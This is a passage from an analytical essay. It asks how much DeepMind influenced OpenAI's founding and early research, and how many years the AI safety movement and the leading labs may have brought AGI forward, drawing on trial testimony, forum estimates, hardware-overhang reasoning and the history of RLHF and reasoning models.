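DeepMind does seem to have influenced what kind of lab OpenAI became. OpenAI promised to publish its work and share its patents, which set it apart from a company that had an owner and kept secrets. Critics objected at once. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared the policy to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk a link to the essay and warned him that open research might increase the danger. When Musk forwarded the message, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI, and that for now sharing everything helped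 with recruitment. So the openness was partly a principle and partly a way to hire people when OpenAI could not outbid its rivals.

DeepMind also competed for OpenAI's first staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and had been cornering people at the field's main conference. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, and it added $100,000 the day after the launch. Brockman's notes from February 2016 record a DeepMind offer of $250,000 to John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, and a much larger verbal offer from Facebook, about $1.25 million, to Wojciech Zaremba, another founding member. OpenAI would have faced expensive competition for researchers even if DeepMind had not existed.

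### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded. At the trial in spring 2026, the two sides disagreed about who had wanted to control the lab but gave similar accounts of why it began. Musk testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he thought had all the money, computers and talent (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Altman testified that OpenAI's founders did not want any one person to control AGI (Fortune, 2026).

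Both sides looked better if they had started OpenAI to protect the public, so their agreement adds less credibility than agreement between opponents usually does. It would be stronger evidence if the fact embarrassed them.

Other testimony is harder to explain as self-promotion. Altman said he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that competing would be hopeless. DeepMind may have discouraged him as well as provoked him. Without it, Google's lead would have looked smaller, and Altman might have hesitated less.

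Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* reports that the first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner with Altman about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. As a defendant, Brockman had a reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own messages support his account. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and in 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

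KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury found against Musk in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't settle why the founders started OpenAI.

### OpenAI's early work on agents

For its first two years, OpenAI did research much like DeepMind's. In April 2016 it released Gym, free software for testing reinforcement learning, which included the Alberta group's Atari games. That December it released Universe, which let a program use games and websites as a person does, through the screen, keyboard and mouse.

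By June 2017 OpenAI's main projects were a program that played the computer game Dota 2 and a robot hand. Dota 2 is played by two teams of five, but OpenAI began with a one-on-one version. In a progress report to Musk, Sutskever wrote that each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that the full game would need experiments at least ten times as large. The program learned by playing against itself, and in August it beat a leading professional.

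Sutskever called this kind of self-play a key path to AGI. An agent that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so the task gets harder as the agent improves. He expected that self-play could produce unlimited intelligence from simple rules. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo had already used self-play.

The robotics project used an algorithm called hindsight experience replay, which extends the memory that DeepMind had used for Atari. A robot that tries to push a puck to a mark and misses gets no reward, so it normally learns very little. The algorithm stores the attempt and also replays it as if the target had been the place where the puck stopped. The replayed attempt counts as a success, so the robot can learn from it.

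Some of this resemblance came directly from DeepMind. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, had interned on DeepMind's deep reinforcement learning team in the summer of 2015. But OpenAI drew just as much on the University of California, Berkeley, where Schulman did his doctorate and where two of OpenAI's advisers, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, worked on robots that learn. The Berkeley group often adjusted an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated bodies to run over obstacles, so by then DeepMind was also borrowing from OpenAI.

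Both labs also had ordinary reasons to choose games. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in his deposition that games suit reinforcement learning because they are closed worlds with a clear goal and reward. A lab founded in 2015 by people from Berkeley and Google would probably have worked on agents anyway, although DeepMind's success had made games the fashionable place to test them.

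### Whether Google Brain would have been enough

Without DeepMind, Google would still have had Google Brain. It employed Sutskever, who testified that he turned down $6 million a year there to join OpenAI. Nadella agreed that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He added that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. Google Brain was therefore the competitor whose computing power OpenAI could not match.

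Altman could therefore have sent much the same email in May 2015 if Google had never bought DeepMind. But a company that used neural networks for photographs and speech would have been much less alarming than one that also owned a lab devoted to AGI. To see Google Brain as a threat to humanity, Musk would have had to believe that AGI was possible and that Page could not be trusted with it. He could have heard Page's views from Page himself, and he might have learned about the danger of AGI from Bostrom, whose book he recommended on Twitter in August 2014. Without Hassabis's warning, though, he might have paid the book less attention.

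William Kiely takes a similar view of OpenAI. He concludes that people worried about AI safety helped create it, because Musk's belief that AI would be enormously important came largely from Bostrom and others like him. He adds that some of them welcomed the new lab, including Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had received $10 million from Musk. But he thinks their help was not necessary and that somebody would probably have started a company like OpenAI eventually.

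The same advocates had helped DeepMind, which makes it harder to say how much DeepMind itself contributed to OpenAI's founding. In 2023 Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom influenced both labs, OpenAI might have started soon after DeepMind even if DeepMind had little influence on it.

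Hagey and Mallaby give more weight to particular people. Hagey describes Altman as ambitious, well connected and likely to look for a very large project. Mallaby describes Musk as bitter that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google instead of to him, and says Musk cited the title of Hassabis's old computer game *Evil Genius* as evidence of Hassabis's character. In these accounts, OpenAI depended on Musk and Altman coming together at the right time, which seems much more a matter of luck than the market competition Kiely describes.

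They explain the events of December 2015 better than Kiely, whose "at some point" could mean 2016 or 2025. But Musk's part may have been easier to replace than they suggest. Roytburg puts his donations at $38 million or more, far less than the $1 billion that OpenAI announced. Vicarious had already raised more than that $38 million, so AGI research could attract that kind of money without him. Musk's fame and his promise to cover the rest of the billion would have been harder to replace, because they helped persuade researchers to turn down better pay.

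DeepMind seems very likely to have affected when OpenAI opened, who paid for it and how it presented itself. It is less likely to have been necessary for someone to start a similar lab, since Altman already had the interest, the contacts and a list of possible donors, and Sutskever was already at Google.

OpenAI might have been less likely to appear if DeepMind had not been sold to Google than if DeepMind had never existed. An independent DeepMind would still have needed money in 2015, and Musk and Thiel already owned shares in it. They might have invested in it again, and Altman would have had less reason to warn Musk about Google. Without DeepMind, they would have had no such lab to support, and anyone who wanted one would have had to start it.

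## How many years earlier things happened

DeepMind may have brought powerful AI forward through its own research or by provoking OpenAI. Several people have estimated by how many years, mostly in forum comments, but their estimates are for the AI safety movement as a whole or for other labs. The number also depends on whether it refers to when work on AGI began or to when it succeeds, because a lab that opens five years late may finish much less than five years late.

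### The numbers people have given

The main exchange took place in 2023 under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). The notice explains why Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, was giving up an office in Berkeley, California, that it had rented for people working on the dangers of AI. One of Oliver Habryka's reasons was that people like those in the office seemed to have made AI arrive sooner. He thought their ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He suspected "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", but he gave no figure.

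Habryka wrote this soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded much of the movement's work. He had lost a lot of trust in the movement, and a few months earlier he had admitted that some of his gloom might come from feeling out of place as it became more professional. He may therefore have been readier than usual to believe it had done harm.

The most detailed answer came from a commenter who had once heard Habryka seem to suggest a speed-up of more than a decade. The commenter granted that labs like DeepMind were more ambitious than ordinary companies, and that this made it respectable to spend millions of dollars on training a general system. But the commenter argued that graphics chips would have kept improving for video games, and that more mundane uses of AI would eventually have set off the same rush. The commenter expected a world that started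 ten years later to reach AGI less than four years after ours, and doubted that our head start was as long as ten years.

Others in the discussion under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* gave numbers with less explanation. One, who was "very angry about what happened", put the expected speed-up at around five years. Someone who appears to be Habryka replied that there was about a 3% chance that people close to the movement had sped things up by more than a decade. The five-year figure surprised another reader, who had thought people believed in a speed-up of 10 to 40 years. Somebody answered that there was no good argument for more than five years, because computing would become cheap enough for someone to try the same things within ten years unless hardware stopped improving.

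In 2023 a forum commenter guessed that people who joined OpenAI out of concern for humanity's future had brought AGI forward by 6 months to 3 years. Someone else guessed that Anthropic had brought it forward by 3 to 5 months, mainly because they thought Anthropic had probably caused ChatGPT and GPT-4 to come out earlier.

| Estimated speed-up | Whose influence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 years | AI safety movement | A late starter can catch up on cheaper hardware |
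| About 5 years on average | AI safety movement | Hardware keeps getting cheaper |
| 3% chance of more than 10 years | AI safety movement | None stated |
| 6 months to 3 years | Safety-minded staff at OpenAI | Their work mattered far more than the movement's donations |
| 3 to 5 months | Anthropic | ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out early because of it |

These estimates are guesses, and nobody showed a calculation. The people who made them read the same forums and had heard one another's arguments, so their rough agreement on a few years is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Nobody can check the guesses yet. Most are about when AGI arrives, and in Shane Legg's view it has not arrived.

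### From the movement to DeepMind

A world without the movement is different from a world without DeepMind's founders, so five years is not necessarily a ceiling for DeepMind, even though it was only one of the labs that the movement helped to start. One commenter listed people who would have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed, including Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hassabis would still have been looking for money without the movement, and if he had been absent instead, Eliezer Yudkowsky would still have been introducing other founders to Peter Thiel.

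It would also be a mistake to divide the five years equally among DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and credit DeepMind with twenty months, because the effect of removing one lab depends on what the others would do. Suppose either of two labs could release a product in 2022, and with neither it would appear in 2027. The product is then delayed only if both labs are removed. But if OpenAI would never have opened without DeepMind, removing DeepMind removes both labs and causes the full five-year delay.

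The estimates therefore apply only loosely to DeepMind. They do suggest that even people who blamed the movement for the AI race mostly put the speedup at a few years. A claim that DeepMind alone sped things up by ten or twenty years would need an argument that none of these commenters gave.

### An earlier start and an earlier finish

Suppose a lab opens in 2010 and reaches some milestone 12 years later, in 2022. In another history, the first such lab opens in 2015 but takes only 9 years, reaching the milestone in 2024. It starts five years later but finishes only two years later, because it makes up three years. The 48-month estimate assumes a similar but larger recovery, with the late starters making up more than six years out of ten.

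A late starter might go faster because of a hardware overhang, meaning cheap computing power not yet used for AI. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in five years, and more people will be able to afford it. The late starter can also skip much of the early lab's work on weak machines, such as finding compute-saving tricks that better chips soon make unnecessary.

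People use the term "compute overhang" loosely. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum discussion, lists several things they may mean by it, including how much small labs could achieve, whether restricting the supply of chips would change anything, and the gap between the computing power needed to train a system and the much smaller amount needed to run it. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom was writing about what happens after somebody builds AGI, when spare computers might let it run in vast numbers of copies. The relevant period for a world without DeepMind is before AGI, when chips may be good enough to train better systems than anyone has tried to build.

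A milestone needs ideas as well as hardware, and some ideas depend on earlier ones. Suppose that computing becomes cheap enough for the milestone in 2022 whatever any lab does, and that the ideas take T years to work out in order. A lab that starts in year S reaches the milestone in 2022 or in year S + T, whichever is later.

| Years needed for the ideas (T) | Finish after a 2010 start | Finish after a 2015 start | Delay |
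|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2022 | 2022 | None |
| 9 | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years |
| 12 | 2022 | 2027 | 5 years |

If the ideas take nine years to work out, the early lab has them by 2019 and then waits three years for the hardware. A rival could start up to three years later without delaying the result. In general, the delay equals the number of years later the rival starts, minus the years the early lab would have spent waiting.

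By this reasoning, if the 48-month estimate is right and starting ten years late delays results by less than four years, the early lab must have spent more than six years waiting for better machines. A lab that started only five years late would then lose no time. Hassabis expected to have the field to himself for roughly five years. In practice, people keep learning while they wait, so starting five years late would probably still cause some delay. If the late lab made up the same share of a five-year gap as of a ten-year one, the delay would be just under two years.

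Hassabis's own memories give the idea some support. When DeepMind's program could not win a point at Pong, he wondered whether the company had started ten or even twenty years too early.

### What would break the argument

The overhang argument fails if progress depends mainly on a long sequence of ideas, as in the last row of the table, because more money and better chips don't help much when each idea requires the one before it.

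Carl Shulman, who studies how AI might develop, has argued that AI is unusually likely to arrive in a period like the present, when the resources going into it are growing so fast. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* replies that this argument works only if all the necessary resources are growing. It argues that although chips and staff have multiplied, original thinking about what intelligence is has grown much less. Many of the new researchers think alike and work on variations of existing methods, and "sequential progress can barely be sped up with more bodies".

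The history of deep learning mostly supports the overhang argument. AlexNet combined fairly old ideas with new chips, and experience replay, which kept DeepMind's Atari program stable, had been published twenty years earlier. The commenter who gave the 48-month figure thought many possible designs would do about as well as the transformer, so a late starter would not need to find a particular one. But nobody knows whether the remaining steps to AGI are of the same kind. The twenty-year gap between experience replay's publication and the Atari program also shows that useful ideas can go unused for a long time. After TD-Gammon, most researchers had given up on combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, and cheaper chips alone did not change their minds.

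Hardware progress may also depend on the labs. If less interest in AI had delayed cheap computing from 2022 to 2025, then in the middle row of the table, the lab that started in 2015 would finish in 2025, three years late instead of two. The size of this effect depends on the date. Nvidia, the main maker of graphics chips, refused to give Hinton a single free card in 2009 and was slow to make deep learning a priority. Gamers paid for most of the progress in those years, so DeepMind's absence would have made little difference. After ChatGPT, companies bought AI chips on an enormous scale and Nvidia designed its products for them. A delay that lasted into the 2020s would therefore have slowed chip development too, and a late starter would have had less spare computing power.

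An overhang is also bad for safety. The same commenter expected people in the late world to be less concerned with safety than we are, and to move through each stage faster. David Manheim's scenario ends similarly. Even if the founders brought AGI forward by two years, they may have given people more time to study weaker systems first.

### Whether people committed to AGI were scarce

The argument for a large speed-up depends more on people than on machines. In October 2022, Habryka wrote that people worried about AGI were responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI". He thought that someone who thinks about AGI all day may be much better at building it than the average AI researcher. He found it somewhat less likely that the movement just attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and would have done well anyway.

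In July 2026 people on an AI safety forum argued over this again. One side said that safety researchers came to help create the labs because, though few in the AI field as a whole, they were a large share of the few people who took AGI seriously. Many researchers at the leading companies now take it seriously, so this side argued that persuading one more person should make little difference. The other side replied that most of the newcomers talk about AGI because it has become respectable, and that people who think for themselves about where AI is going are still rare. It argued that these people speed up AI development by working out what to build next and often building it.

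The two sides disagree mainly about the present, so they are closer on DeepMind than they seem. Both accept that few people were committed to AGI when the labs began. That supports the case that DeepMind's founders made a difference, because they were committed to AGI in 2010, when it could damage a career.

But the few people willing to work on AGI early make it arrive sooner only if nobody could do the same work later without them. Working on AGI took conviction in 2010, but curiosity is enough once anyone with a gaming card can train an interesting model at home. The commenter who gave the 48-month figure had done "somewhat fringe AI stuff for funsies" before turning to safety, and felt sure that someone like that would have noticed what larger models could do.

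The July 2026 debate also covered Anthropic, which started far behind DeepMind and OpenAI and caught up with them. One participant said this was because its staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously than their competitors did. It could just as easily be evidence for the overhang, since Anthropic opened in 2021, more than ten years after DeepMind, and took less than ten years to catch up. But this evidence is limited, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought what they had learned there. Without the earlier labs, a latecomer would have had cheap chips but no such experience.

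### The objection from language models

Today's leading systems grew out of language models, which begin by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. DeepMind became famous for game-playing agents. Because Hassabis had doubts about text, the lab was slow to see how much OpenAI was gaining just by making its models larger. If the work on games wasn't a step toward AGI, DeepMind may have had almost no effect on when AGI arrives, however early it started.

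DeepMind may even have slowed progress. OpenAI spent much of its first two years on games and robots, partly because DeepMind's success had made such work fashionable. Without that example, OpenAI might have turned to language sooner.

The main reply is that reinforcement learning came back, and that DeepMind had a hand in it. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to train agents to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to score. Their method shows a person two short video clips of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that agrees with these choices. If it scores the clips A and B, then the chance it assigns to the person preferring the first is

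e^A / (e^A + e^B)

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores instead of game points. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

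For a language model, people compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained first on human examples and then in this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that this line of research had removed an obstacle to selling AI and caused "a huge uptick in investment", which might set off a race between Microsoft and Google. If he is right, work that Legg and his colleagues did partly for safety may have sped up AI more than anything DeepMind did with Atari.

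Reinforcement learning became even more important with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the paper *DeepSeek-R1* explained how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its own. Its researchers had a finished language model try each mathematics problem several times, and a simple program checked the final answers. Training then made the steps in better-than-average attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above that average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so each right attempt has a stronger effect on the model. On a difficult American mathematics contest, this training raised the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt from 15.6% to over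 70%.

This is much closer to what Hassabis had in mind in 2010 than GPT-3 was, and AlphaGo Zero had learned Go in a similar way.

However, the reply supports the importance of reinforcement learning more than the importance of DeepMind. DeepSeek's training method descends from one that John Schulman and others developed at OpenAI, in the Berkeley tradition, and it doesn't use the Q-values of DeepMind's Atari program. DeepSeek's researchers also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo, but gave it up, partly because a sentence can continue in far more ways than a game of Go. The training also had to start from a capable language model, since a model that never solves a problem has no good attempts to learn from.

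DeepMind's influence on language models was therefore mostly indirect. The lab made reinforcement learning prestigious, so more students learned it, and it helped to show that people's judgements could serve as a reward. Both could have happened later without delaying language models. Under fairly pessimistic assumptions about the other groups, somebody else would have built a program like DeepMind's Atari player in about 2015 instead of 2013. That would still have been two years before the paper on human preferences and nine years before o1.
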